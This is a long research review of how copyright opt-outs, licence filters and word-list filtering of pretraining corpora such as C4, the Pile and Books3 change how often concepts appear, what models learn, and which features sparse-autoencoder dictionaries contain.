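A filter can make a topic rarer even when nobody meant it to. This happened in C4, though not for legal reasons, when Google's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the corpus with and without that step. The word list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%.

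Dodge and colleagues then used a classifier to label pages by English dialect. The filter removed 42% of the pages in African American English, 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Counted in pages, the retention ratios are 0.63, 0.74 and 1.02. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are rough, but the differences are large. In a random sample of the removed pages, only 31% belonged to largely sexual clusters. Other clusters covered medicine, science, law and politics.

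The removed pages were also longer. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the pages that stayed, based on totals that Dodge and colleagues report. This is presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Bandy and Vincent checked the books in BookCorpus against a list of the same name and found matches in about 1.3% of sentences, or nearly 90 sentences per book on average. So C4 probably doesn't include a whole novel even if someone has posted it online. Copyright removals and word filters can therefore remove the same kind of text for unrelated reasons.

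These audits are three to six years old. They describe corpora that interpretability researchers still use, but not the training data of the leading models in 2026. Newer audits cover other topics. *FineWeb-CLaR* (2026) annotates a large web corpus by culture, language and region, and estimates the mix of 14 cultural categories for each of 5,954 locales. Comparing such annotations before and after opt-outs are applied could show whether opt-outs remove a larger share of text from some regions than from others. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reviews what developers disclose about pretraining data when they release models, and notes that the size of a corpus does not establish its origins or the distribution of its contents. If a developer publishes only a token count, outsiders cannot calculate a retention ratio.

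### Long narrative and hidden motives

A novelist can show both what a character says and what the character privately wants, so when the character lies, the text also contains evidence of the lie. Such passages may have been concentrated in the removed books, but nobody appears to have counted them, and a keyword search would miss most of them.

The loss of long documents is easier to establish. The average document in Books3 is 538 KiB, or roughly 137,000 tokens, while the average page in Pile-CC is 4.3 KiB. Of the parts of the Pile that remain after the removals, only Project Gutenberg and a set of chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system have documents that average more than 100 KiB.

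Removing books may matter less for small models such as Pythia, which processes at most 2,048 tokens at a time, about 1.5% of an average book in Books3. Even with a book in its training data, Pythia could not connect a motive introduced in chapter two with its exposure in chapter twenty. It could learn only from scenes in which the motive and the deception appear close together. Models that process much longer passages could lose more when books are removed.

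Project Gutenberg's old novels stay, which also limits the loss. If hidden motives are ten times as common in whole books as elsewhere, and equally common in old and new books, their retention ratio is 0.54. A concept that occurs only in whole books still keeps 0.19 of its frequency if it is equally common in old and new ones.

Court opinions also contain plenty of deceit, and their share of the corpus rises by a third. How often lying appears in the corpus might therefore change less than how it is described. A model or dictionary trained on it would get fewer examples of lies narrated from the liar's point of view and more of lies described afterwards by a judge.

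Fiction can be scarce even without legal removal. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes an index of about 600 billion tokens that stands in for typical pretraining data. For narrative fiction, the index includes one collection, the self-published books that appear in the Pile as BookCorpus2. If that collection is about the same size as in the Pile, it makes up roughly 0.2% of the index. Removing it on copyright grounds would barely shrink the index but would take out its only dedicated source of fiction.

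### Spoken dialogue

Pile Uncopyrighted has no subtitles. It may also lack the concepts that people express in speech, but this is conjecture, since subtitles are only one record of how people talk. The corpus still has technical chat, Hacker News comments, the Enron emails and speeches to the European Parliament, though most of this is typed or formal. It also has interviews from web pages and dialogue from the old novels, written in the style of their time.

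The subtitles made up only 2.15% of the Pile, so removing them alone makes a concept much rarer only if it is extremely concentrated in them. A concept ten times as common in the subtitles as in all other text has a retention ratio of 0.84, and one a hundred times as common has a ratio of 0.32. Casual words such as "yeah" and "oh", which are prominent in the subtitle topics reported by Gao and colleagues, might come close to these levels. A subject like divorce or burglary almost certainly doesn't, because people write about it in many other kinds of text.

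Scripted drama is more likely to be lost than speech in general. EleutherAI included film and television subtitles partly as examples of fiction not written as prose. Polite threats and jokes that depend on an interruption may be common in screenplays but rare in chat logs. The Common Pile restores a lot of speech through transcripts of openly licensed videos, but it would restore much less drama because studios rarely release films and series under open licences.

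### Modern prose

Most web text is recent. Dodge and colleagues sampled a million addresses from C4 and used the date the Internet Archive first recorded each page as a rough guide to its age. The archive had dates for about 65% of the addresses in C4. The researchers estimate that 92% of the pages dated from 2011 to 2019, so losing modern books would not make modern vocabulary rare.

Removing these texts leaves Pile Uncopyrighted with no modern book-length prose, except for any books that the web crawl happened to catch. The remaining novels all date from before 1919, so their examples of deception can include forged wills and intercepted letters but not stolen passwords. If a dictionary learns to represent fictional deception mainly from these novels, its features might respond less well to deception in modern settings. No published experiment appears to have tested this.

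There may be a second gap between about 1930 and 1995. Most books from those years are too recent to be in the public domain and were written before publishing on the web was common. Large amounts of some other writing from the period remain, including court opinions, patents from 1976 onwards and medical abstracts from 1946 onwards. Fiction, memoir and popular history probably survive less well. This is an inference from copyright terms and the ages of the sources, and it would take some work to check because the Pile has no date field for its documents.

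### Code under copyleft or without a licence

Pile Uncopyrighted, the monology copy of the Pile, keeps all of the Pile's code. EleutherAI selected GitHub projects with more than 100 stars and didn't filter them by licence, so copyleft projects were eligible too. Dictionaries trained on this copy should, if anything, have more features for code than dictionaries trained on the full Pile.

The Stack and the Common Pile are the corpora that select code by licence, which determines what code a model or dictionary is trained on. Elazar and colleagues count about 1.5 trillion tokens in The Stack and describe its licence rule, but they don't analyse the code that the rule excluded. No study appears to have compared how often particular programming concepts occur in the accepted and the rejected code, so any list of concepts that become rarer is guesswork.

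The names of functions inside the Linux kernel should become much rarer, because that code is copyleft. The general concept of a device driver should survive, since FreeBSD, another operating system, has many drivers under a permissive licence. The effect of removing code without a licence is harder to predict. If much of it is coursework and abandoned hobby projects, its removal may reduce examples of beginners' mistakes more than coverage of any algorithm.

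### How much does the web preserve?

People often quote books, review them, summarise their plots and write new stories about their characters. Some websites also host the books themselves. Dodge and colleagues found that the publishing platform Scribd was among the 25 largest sources of text in C4, but they did not count how much of C4 is copyrighted.

An experiment by Gao and colleagues gives the best available indication of how well web text substitutes for the removed parts. They trained models of the same design, with 1.3 billion parameters, on samples of about 40 GB from different corpora. They then measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of unseen text. A lower number means better prediction. The comparison between the Pile and unfiltered English web text came out as follows:

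| Test text | Trained on the Pile | Trained on web text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus2 | 1.061 | 1.091 | 3% |
| Books3 | 1.073 | 1.137 | 6% |
| OpenWebText2 | 0.994 | 1.073 | 8% |
| YoutubeSubtitles | 1.427 | 1.561 | 9% |
| OpenSubtitles | 1.091 | 1.214 | 11% |
| Research preprints | 0.795 | 1.264 | 59% |
| GitHub | 0.560 | 0.930 | 66% |

A model trained on web text predicted books almost as well as one trained on the Pile. It did somewhat worse on subtitles, and badly on preprints and code. If modern books contained a lot of material that the web lacks, the gap between the two models on Books3 should have been larger.

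The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about concepts. At the Pile's usual weights, a 40 GB sample contains only about 5 GB of Books3, so the Pile model wasn't trained on many books either. The score also averages over every byte, so common words dominate it. A concept that occurs once per million tokens could disappear without visibly changing the score.

Fan fiction would be the closest replacement for novels, but the Pile has no dedicated source of it. Gao and colleagues knew of hundreds of GiB of it but left it out for practical reasons. They also collected stories from Literotica, a site for erotic fiction, but dropped them, partly because of the stereotypes they contained. Any fan fiction in Pile Uncopyrighted came from the general web crawl.

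A novel may also show a character manipulating others without ever using the word "manipulative", while a reviewer uses it to describe the character. If the novels are removed and the reviews stay, the word could become more frequent per token even as scenes of manipulation become rare. A keyword count would then give a retention ratio above 1 for a concept that had lost most of its examples. Some researchers have asked models to fill in missing character names with Books3, but this tests memory of particular books, not how many scenes of manipulation remain. To estimate that, a person or a language model would have to read samples of the removed and the remaining text and count the scenes.

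## What happens to a model trained without the removed text?

Filtering a training corpus makes some concepts rarer, but a model trained on it may still learn them. It may learn a concept just as well if mentions fall from a million to a hundred thousand, but may not if they fall from a thousand to a hundred. Some researchers have compared how often a fact appears in the training text with how the model represents it internally. Others have trained models with and without contested text and compared their test scores.

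### How many examples does a representation need?

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Each relation links subjects to objects, as "plays the instrument" links Miles Davis to the trumpet. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it computes an activation $\mathbf{s}$ for the name at a middle layer. Several layers later it computes an activation $\mathbf{o}$, from which it predicts "trumpet". The computation in between is complicated, but for some relations a single linear map can replace it:

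$$\mathbf{o} = F(\mathbf{s}, c) \approx \beta W\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $F$ is the model's own computation and $c$ is the rest of the prompt, which includes solved examples of the same relation. Fitting the map takes four steps:

1. Run the model on eight subject-object pairs from the relation.
2. For each pair, compute the Jacobian $\partial F/\partial \mathbf{s}$, a matrix that gives the change in each entry of $\mathbf{o}$ when an entry of $\mathbf{s}$ changes slightly.
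3. Average the eight Jacobians to get $W$, and average the remainders $F(\mathbf{s}, c) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial \mathbf{s}}\mathbf{s}$ to get $\mathbf{b}$.
4. Multiply $W$ by a number $\beta$, chosen for each relation, because the averaged matrix gives too shallow a slope.

The main measure of a map's quality is its causality, the share of edits based on the map that change the model's answer as intended. For example, the researchers use the map to work out how to change the activation for Miles Davis so that the model should answer "guitar" instead, then make the change and check the answer. Probes and sparse autoencoders also depend on linear structure, so a relation that no linear map captures may be hard for them to read too, though Merullo and colleagues didn't test either tool.

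They fitted maps for OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, and for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. For the OLMo models, they wrote a program that searched the training batches, about 2 trillion tokens, for some 10,000 subjects and objects and counted how often a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. The batches for GPT-J were not available, so they counted co-occurrences within whole documents of the Pile, which gives slightly higher numbers.

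In the OLMo models, causality correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object co-occurred, compared with 0.66 for the subject's own frequency and 0.59 for the object's. Merullo and colleagues call a relation nearly perfectly linear if its causality exceeds 0.9. Relations reached that level, on average, once their pairs co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training text, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. Across the OLMo checkpoints, saved after between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens, it made little difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. Larger models may need fewer examples, but three models are too few to establish this.

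The relation between stars and their constellations, which is rare, is the most useful case for predicting blind spots. Given examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality of its linear map was only 44%. Stars and their constellations co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model had learned most of the facts without forming the simple structure that a linear tool could use. If a legal removal made other facts this rare, a model might keep answering correctly while a tool could no longer detect what the model was using to answer. Only one other relation, between products and the companies that make them, showed a comparable gap between accuracy and causality.

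As a rough calculation, suppose the pairs in some relation co-occur 3,000 times on average in the Pile, and a developer trains a new GPT-J in one pass over Pile Uncopyrighted. If the mentions are evenly spread, about 2,250 remain, which is still above GPT-J's threshold for linear structure. If they are ten times as common in the removed text as elsewhere, only about 690 remain, and the linear structure might not form. The count falls further than the retention ratio of 0.31 suggests because the corpus is also shorter.

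Merullo and colleagues caution that they cannot draw causal conclusions, because they did not train models on versions of the corpus in which the facts appeared at different frequencies. Frequent facts may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as how plainly people state them. The result also covers only facts whose subject and object can be counted in text. For eight commonsense relations, such as the outside colour of a fruit, the correlation fell to 0.42, perhaps because counting word pairs is a poor way to measure how often those ideas appear. Deceit would be even harder to count, since no pair of words marks each time a character lies. The thresholds for such a concept might be higher or lower, or might not exist.

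### Can outsiders estimate what a model has read?

Merullo and colleagues also used measurements of the model to estimate how often a term occurs in the training text. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the quality of the linear maps, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the model's accuracy. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within a factor of ten of the true number.

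For objects in relations that the random forest had not seen, about 70% of the estimates were correct. The method also worked to some extent on a different model:

| Inputs for estimating object frequency | Fitted on OLMo-7B, tested on GPT-J | Fitted on GPT-J, tested on OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the linear maps | 65% | 49% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 42% | 41% |
| None (always guess the average) | 31% | 41% |

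Estimating how often a subject and object co-occur was harder. On OLMo-7B, estimates from the linear measures were correct 68% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the average.

A regression like this would help auditors of models whose developers don't disclose the training data, but it is too coarse to detect most legal removals. Even a concept ten times as common in the five parts missing from Pile Uncopyrighted as in the rest keeps nearly a third of its frequency after the removal, a change well within a factor of ten. Individual estimates can also be far off. The regression estimated 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes in GPT-J's training data from the fact that the star Arcturus belongs to it, when the true count was 2,817. It estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, but 131 from the same fact about Prince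 Harry. The true count was 27,094.

### What do web opt-outs cost?

The cleanest test of legal filtering compares models whose training data differ only in whether opted-out text was removed. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, call the resulting difference in test scores the data compliance gap. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed 8% of the tokens by applying the same retroactive opt-out rule as the Apertus developers. News and science pages became somewhat less common and personal blogs more common, but the mix of topics barely changed.

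They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version. Across ten benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 and the compliant model 42.8. They also trained a model without pages from 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. It averaged 42.6.

These averages are less informative than they look. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, where it scored 57.5 against 52.2. Random guessing gives 50. Without WinoGrande, the unfiltered model leads by 41.4 to 41.1. Both models also scored close to chance on a five-option commonsense test (20.8 and 20.2). A test on which a model is already guessing cannot show that it has lost anything. The results do rule out a large general decline, since both models scored well above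 chance, and nearly the same, on several other benchmarks.

On narrower tests, the compliant model did worse with facts drawn from tables and lists, and with claims that people had altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues think this is because scientific sites publish many tables, and because newspaper text helps models resist false claims.

To test the effect on medical knowledge, the researchers added pages from medical sites that had opted out, such as WebMD and BioMed Central, late in the training of compliant models. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, models trained with these pages scored 63.0 on biomedical research questions, up from 61.4 without them, and 46.9 on public health and science claims, up from 44.5. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the biomedical score fell from 57.4 to 57.0 and the health and science score rose from 41.5 to 42.1. Adding mathematics and science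 pages to the longer run also raised the health and science score, by 1.1 points. Leaving out medical pages could plausibly reduce a model's medical knowledge, but the evidence is a gain of about two points from adding them in one training run.

Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from New York Times articles. The unfiltered model answered 28.9% correctly and the compliant model 27.5%, a difference of 14 questions that could easily be due to chance. A compliant model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens scored 30.2%. More training on other text can therefore improve accuracy on these questions as much as including the newspaper's articles.

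This is partly because removing a website doesn't remove all copies of its text. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for documents that shared a run of 50 words or word pieces with pages from the New York Times. The share of documents with a match fell from 0.354% to 0.267%, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the remaining matches were articles that other sites had republished. For Medical Xpress, a health news site, about nine tenths of the overlap remained.

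The Apertus developers applied the opt-out rule to crawls going back to 2013 (*Apertus*, 2025) and kept it for the next version, which also handles images. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that excluding sites known to refuse crawlers would remove about 2% of MINT-1T, a large dataset that mixes web text and images, while keeping only sites whose robots.txt file the team already had on record would remove about 96%. Researchers therefore cannot predict the effect of one rule from an experiment on the other, even if both are meant to respect the same wishes.

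### Which books and newspapers help?

The most direct experiment on copyrighted books was done in Norway. After publishers asked for compensation in 2023, the government had the National Library measure how much the publishers' works contributed to language models. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian, and Norwegian rights holders consented to the research. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each.

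Their base corpus had about 40 billion words and no restricted books or newspapers. An extended corpus had 82 billion words, including about 18 billion from restricted books and 9 billion from restricted newspapers. They trained one model from scratch on each corpus for the same number of steps. They tested both models on 28 Norwegian tasks, grouped into nine skills, and added up the nine scores. The extended model scored 441.8 and the base model 414.0, a gain of 6.7%.

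The two corpora differ in more than the copyrighted works. To keep the balance of languages, the team also added more foreign text to the extended corpus. It has almost three times as much Wikipedia text as the base corpus and twice as much code. The same comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English, showed a gain of only 0.6%. Mistral's undisclosed training data may have included similar books, or a model already trained on so much text may gain little from more.

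A further experiment took the finished base model and trained it for 10,000 more steps on one type of copyrighted text at a time:

| Text added | Change in total score |
|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | +6.4% |
| All books and newspapers | +5.2% |
| Nonfiction books | +3.2% |
| All books | +3.2% |
| Translated books | −1.1% |
| Fiction | −1.4% |

The team lists no control model that received 10,000 extra steps on ordinary text, so the figures combine the effect of the new text with the effect of more training. The harm attributed to fiction may therefore be partly due to the extra training. On reading comprehension and summarisation, every model given the new text did worse than the base model, including those that improved overall.

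Comparing the model trained on fiction with the one trained on nonfiction avoids that problem, because both had the same number of extra training steps. The fiction model scored 19 points lower in total. Two of the nine skills account for all of that gap. One covers Norwegian usage, including comma placement, grammatical correction and idioms. The other covers social bias and common misconceptions. The fiction model did slightly better on commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension, and it wrote the most varied text of all the models.

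The experiment gives little reason to think that removing novels damages the skills developers usually test. But no task required a model to work out whether a character was lying, or why, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained without novels represents hidden motives less well. De la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests of plot understanding and creative writing.

The project also included a small, unplanned removal of text for legal reasons. After learning the results, some rights holders objected to the release of the base models, which had been trained on newspaper text under an older agreement. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text, only about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained new models, which performed on par with the originals.

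Outside researchers can't inspect the Norwegian models that learned from restricted books, because the team agreed not to release them. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a smaller project, fine-tuned one model on 2,657 articles and another on only the 1,431 with permissive licences, then released only the second. Pairs like these would be ideal for comparing internal representations, but legal doubts keep one model in each pair private.

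### Can open text alone produce a capable model?

The Common Pile tests a much stricter form of filtering. Before training its Comma models, EleutherAI compared the corpus with others by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each. The Common Pile model beat those trained on three other openly licensed corpora on every benchmark, and beat the model trained on the original Pile on most. It also scored highest on two tests of school and academic knowledge, ahead of the model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered corpus of ordinary web pages.

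It did significantly worse than models trained on FineWeb or the Pile on three tests of everyday common sense. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of an ordinary scene. In PIQA, it picks which of two ways to do a physical task would work, and in CommonsenseQA it answers general questions about daily life. The full 7-billion-parameter Comma models showed the same pattern. On over half the benchmarks, the version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat older models of similar size and training, with a large lead in code, but it lagged on HellaSwag and PIQA.

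The contents of the corpus probably explain this. Research papers make up about 34% of the training mixture, and books old enough to be in the public domain make up only about 2%. The mixture has no dedicated source of modern fiction. EleutherAI cites evidence that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little of any of these, partly because few people attach an open licence to posts about their hobbies.

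This result is the best available sign that licence filtering can weaken a whole area of knowledge while other scores stay high. The corpora differ in much more than their licences, so it isn't proof. EleutherAI chose how often to repeat each source partly by how well small models trained on it performed, and it also filtered the text for quality and toxicity. Most people would not have guessed the weakened area from the lawsuits, which mainly concern books and journalism.

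### Does a model need the book itself?

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) estimated the effect of including a single book in Books3, which comparisons of whole corpora cannot show. The study tested commercial models on 12,916 books, about half of them from Books3. It removed a name from each of up to 100 short passages per book and asked the model to supply it. The passages rarely give enough context to work out the name, so a correct answer usually means that the model was trained on the text or on a good deal of material about it.

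A direct comparison would mislead, because the books in Books3 may simply be better known. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used the uneven way in which pirates had collected them. Almost 14% of Books3 comes from just two years, 2013 and 2014, while books from 2022 are absent or very rare. For each publication year $t$, they computed

$$\text{Share}_t = \frac{\text{number of Books3 titles published in year } t}{\text{number of Books3 titles}}$$

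They first used this share to predict whether each book was in Books3, then measured how the model's accuracy changed with the predicted value. The estimate therefore uses only the differences in inclusion that come from publication year. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, works if a book's publication year affects the model's accuracy only by changing whether the book is in Books3.

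| Model | Average accuracy | Estimated effect of inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | +2.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 11% | +2.3 points |
| Llama 70B | 15% | +1.3 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | +1.1 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | +1.0 point |
| Llama 8B | 4% | +0.1 points (indistinguishable from zero) |

The effect was 21% to 23% of average accuracy for the two GPT models and 7% to 9% for Llama 70B, Gemini and Claude. It was larger for books with few reviews on Goodreads. For books with more than a thousand reviews, the estimate was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj describe as puzzling. They attribute the overall pattern to models having few substitutes for an obscure book, whereas a model can learn about a famous one from summaries, reviews and quotations.

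Publication year probably has some influence of its own. A book from 2022 had little time to attract reviews before developers collected their training data, which would exaggerate the effect of Books3. Very old books would have the opposite effect, since they are rare in Books3 but often freely available online. The estimates changed little when Jia and Nagaraj controlled for popularity and ratings. They obtained the text of every book, including the control books, from the pirate library LibGen. If a developer trained on a copy of LibGen, its training data would have included the control books too, and the true effect of training on a book would be larger than the estimate.

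The result for Llama 8B is informative because outsiders know more about its training. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes it as public knowledge that Meta trained the first three generations of Llama on Books3. Llama 8B was therefore trained on the books, yet including them made no measurable difference to its answers. Removing a book from such a model's training data would remove little of this kind of knowledge, because the model had little to begin with. The same may be true of the 1.5-billion-parameter models that Fan and colleagues tested, so the small gap they found is weak evidence about larger models.

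### Can an average score hide a lost concept?

A model can lose a rare concept while its average benchmark score barely changes. In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, ten might depend on a concept concentrated in the removed text. If accuracy on those ten fell from 80% to 25%, the total score would fall by about half a point. By comparison, the two models that Fan and colleagues compared differed by five points on WinoGrande alone, with no evidence that the difference was meaningful.

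A model that answers correctly may still lack a representation that interpretability tools can read, as the constellations example shows. Nobody appears to have fitted linear maps or trained dictionaries on both the compliant and unfiltered models and compared the results. Studies of legal filtering have measured test scores and recall. Researchers who removed toxic or hazardous text have come closer to testing the concepts that safety tools look for.

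However, most of the measured effects are small, at a few points or less, and the clearest ones concern particular books and specialised subjects. The opt-out experiments removed only 8% of the text, which is too little to make most concepts rare. No one appears to have trained matching models on the Pile and Pile Uncopyrighted, where the removal is three times as large and includes nearly all the modern books.

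The frequency thresholds also suggest that common ideas in large training runs would stay well above the threshold even after a large removal. A concept that occurs once per million tokens appears about 2 million times in the 2 trillion tokens used for OLMo-7B. If a quarter of that text were removed, and the concept were a hundred times as common in the removed part as in the rest, nearly 60,000 mentions would remain, far more than the 1,000 co-occurrences that an average pair needed. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens would fall from 2,000 mentions to about 60.

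This estimate suggests that a model trained without the removed text is much more likely to miss a minor character or an obscure event than a concept like flirtation or betrayal. The estimate is least reliable for ideas that take many pages to develop, because it treats each mention as a complete example.

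## How does the text used to train a dictionary decide which features it contains?

A model trained on trillions of tokens can learn a concept that appears in a tiny fraction of them. A dictionary has room for fewer concepts because the researcher fixes its number of features before training. Training assigns those features to only some of the concepts in the dictionary corpus, so removing text from that corpus can change which concepts get a feature.

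### The frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs in a model that could list them all. They also examined which concepts get a feature of their own, using chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 single-word names in each category. For each one, they gave the model a prompt ending with the concept's name, noted the five features that activated most strongly on the last token, and had Claude write an explanation of each feature. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. A feature for mid-twentieth-century physicists in general would not count as a feature for Richard Feynman.

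They also counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the dictionary corpus. Elements that the text often mentions almost always had a feature, and elements that it rarely mentions did not. The chance of having a feature rose with frequency along an S-shaped curve. In all three of their dictionaries, the curve crossed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of alive features:

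| Features in the dictionary | Share that never activated | Alive features | One over alive features, per 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 97 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 37 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 8.5 |

In the largest dictionary, a concept must therefore appear about 8 times per 100 million tokens to have an even chance of getting its own feature. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive features.

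These counts are rough because, for example, the search for "lead" also found the verb. The text also affects how many features count as alive, because Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. A concept mentioned 8 times per 100 million tokens appears in such a sample less than once on average. If its mentions are scattered at random, a working feature that responds only to that concept would look dead in almost half of such samples. Legal filtering could cause the same mistake on a larger scale, since a feature for something found only in novels will look dead in any sample without them.

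### Why do frequent concepts get the features?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain the pattern with a simplified model. Suppose each concept is a single direction that is either present in an activation or absent, and concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of the activations. Without a feature for the concept, the dictionary fails to rebuild that part of the activation and incurs a loss of 1 whenever the concept occurs. With a feature, it rebuilds that part perfectly and incurs only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, which is less than 1. A feature for concept $i$ therefore lowers the average loss by

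$$\Delta_i = p_i\,(1 - \lambda)$$

Giving a concept its own feature lowers the loss in proportion to how often the concept occurs in the text used to train the dictionary. A dictionary with $N$ features therefore reaches its lowest loss by using them for the $N$ most frequent concepts in that text. A concept's frequency in the pretraining data matters only indirectly, by affecting how the model represents the concept.

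The threshold that Templeton and colleagues found would follow if concepts obey Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a text is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. The rarest concept to get a feature would be the $N$th most common, with a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues suggest this connection but call it speculative.

If this account is right, removing books mostly changes which features a dictionary has, not how many. Concepts that appear mostly in the books fall in the ranking, and concepts from the remaining text take their places. A dictionary trained on Pile Uncopyrighted should have about as many alive features as one trained on the full Pile, so counting them wouldn't reveal the loss.

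Some concepts vary continuously instead of being either present or absent, and a dictionary can represent these slightly better with every extra feature. Michaud and colleagues worry that training might keep adding features for a few common concepts like these instead of learning rarer ones. In one of their simulations, a dictionary with 100 million features learned only 3 million concepts. They don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. On artificial data in which a concept's strength also varied, extra features soon stopped helping, which would leave room for rare concepts. If real dictionaries do have this problem, removing text would eliminate features even for some concepts that the simple model predicts are common enough to keep them.

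### Same model, different text

Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text very similar to the model's training text, so their results can't show whether a rare concept lacks a feature because of the model or because of the dictionary. To find out, a researcher has to keep the model fixed and change only the text used to train the dictionary.

In an informal experiment reported in *Circuits Updates* (2024), Anthropic's interpretability team changed the text used to train a dictionary. At first, even the largest dictionary had few features specific to biological weapons, and the closest ones concerned dangerous or illegal items more generally. The team then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training text, and the resulting dictionary had features for narrower topics within the subject. Since the model itself hadn't changed, the relevant information was presumably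 in its activations all along.

That experiment added text, but removing text should have the opposite effect. The note is brief and gives no feature counts from before and after, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like a colleague's preliminary results. Synthetic text also may not fully replace human writing. In a follow-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, classifiers using features from a dictionary trained with the synthetic text did best on synthetic test passages, but classifiers using the raw activations did slightly better on passages written by people.

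Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, ran a more controlled comparison using Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot from Alibaba. They trained two dictionaries on activations from the same layer, one using text from Pile Uncopyrighted and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. Each dictionary had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. They put both corpora into Qwen's chat format so that any difference between the dictionaries would come from the content rather than the formatting markers.

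They tested the dictionaries on the refusal direction, which earlier researchers had found in chatbots. It is the difference between the average activation at the end of harmful requests and the average at the end of harmless ones:

$$\mathbf{d} = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Kissane and colleagues computed it from 64 pairs of requests. A good dictionary should be able to rebuild this direction from a few features. To measure how many it needs, they took three steps:

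1. Find how much each feature's average strength differs between the harmful and harmless requests.
2. Keep the $k$ features with the largest differences.
3. Fit the best weighted sum of those features' directions to $\mathbf{d}$, and measure the remaining error.

More than 32 features from the Pile dictionary were needed to outperform one feature from the chat dictionary. The chat dictionary's top three features were also easier to understand. Two activated at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third activated at the end of harmless ones. The Pile dictionary also had a feature that activated at the end of harmless requests, but its top two features had little visible connection to refusal. One often activated at the end of a chatbot's answer, and the other on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

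A dictionary trained on only the users' requests, about 100 million tokens, still rebuilt the chatbot's refusal direction better than the dictionary trained on four times as much text from the Pile, so the kind of text mattered more here than the amount. Kissane and colleagues also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before its training as a chatbot. The base-model dictionary trained on chat rebuilt the chatbot's refusal direction better than the chatbot's own dictionary trained on the Pile. For this task, the choice of text also mattered more than which version of the model the activations came from.

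The experiment shows that a dictionary can represent a safety-relevant concept badly because its corpus contains too little relevant text, even when the model represents the concept clearly enough to act on it. It doesn't show harm from legal filtering, although Pile Uncopyrighted is a legally filtered corpus. The corpus lacked chat data, and the full Pile has no substantial collection of people making requests to chatbots either, so restoring its novels and subtitles would probably not have helped. The experiment covers one small model and one dictionary per corpus, and Kissane and colleagues note that other types of sparse autoencoder might behave differently. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) reports a similar benefit from matching the training text to the subject, which in that study was medicine.

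### What would removing books do?

Nobody appears to have run such a comparison for books, so the effect has to be extrapolated from the threshold. In a dictionary with 12 million alive features, the threshold at which a concept has an even chance of having its own feature is about 8 mentions per 100 million tokens. Suppose a concept has 15 mentions per 100 million tokens in the full corpus and is ten times as common in the removed text as elsewhere. With a removal the size of Pile Uncopyrighted's, its retention ratio is 0.31, which leaves fewer than 5 mentions per 100 million tokens. Its chance of having its own feature therefore falls from above 50% to below 50%.

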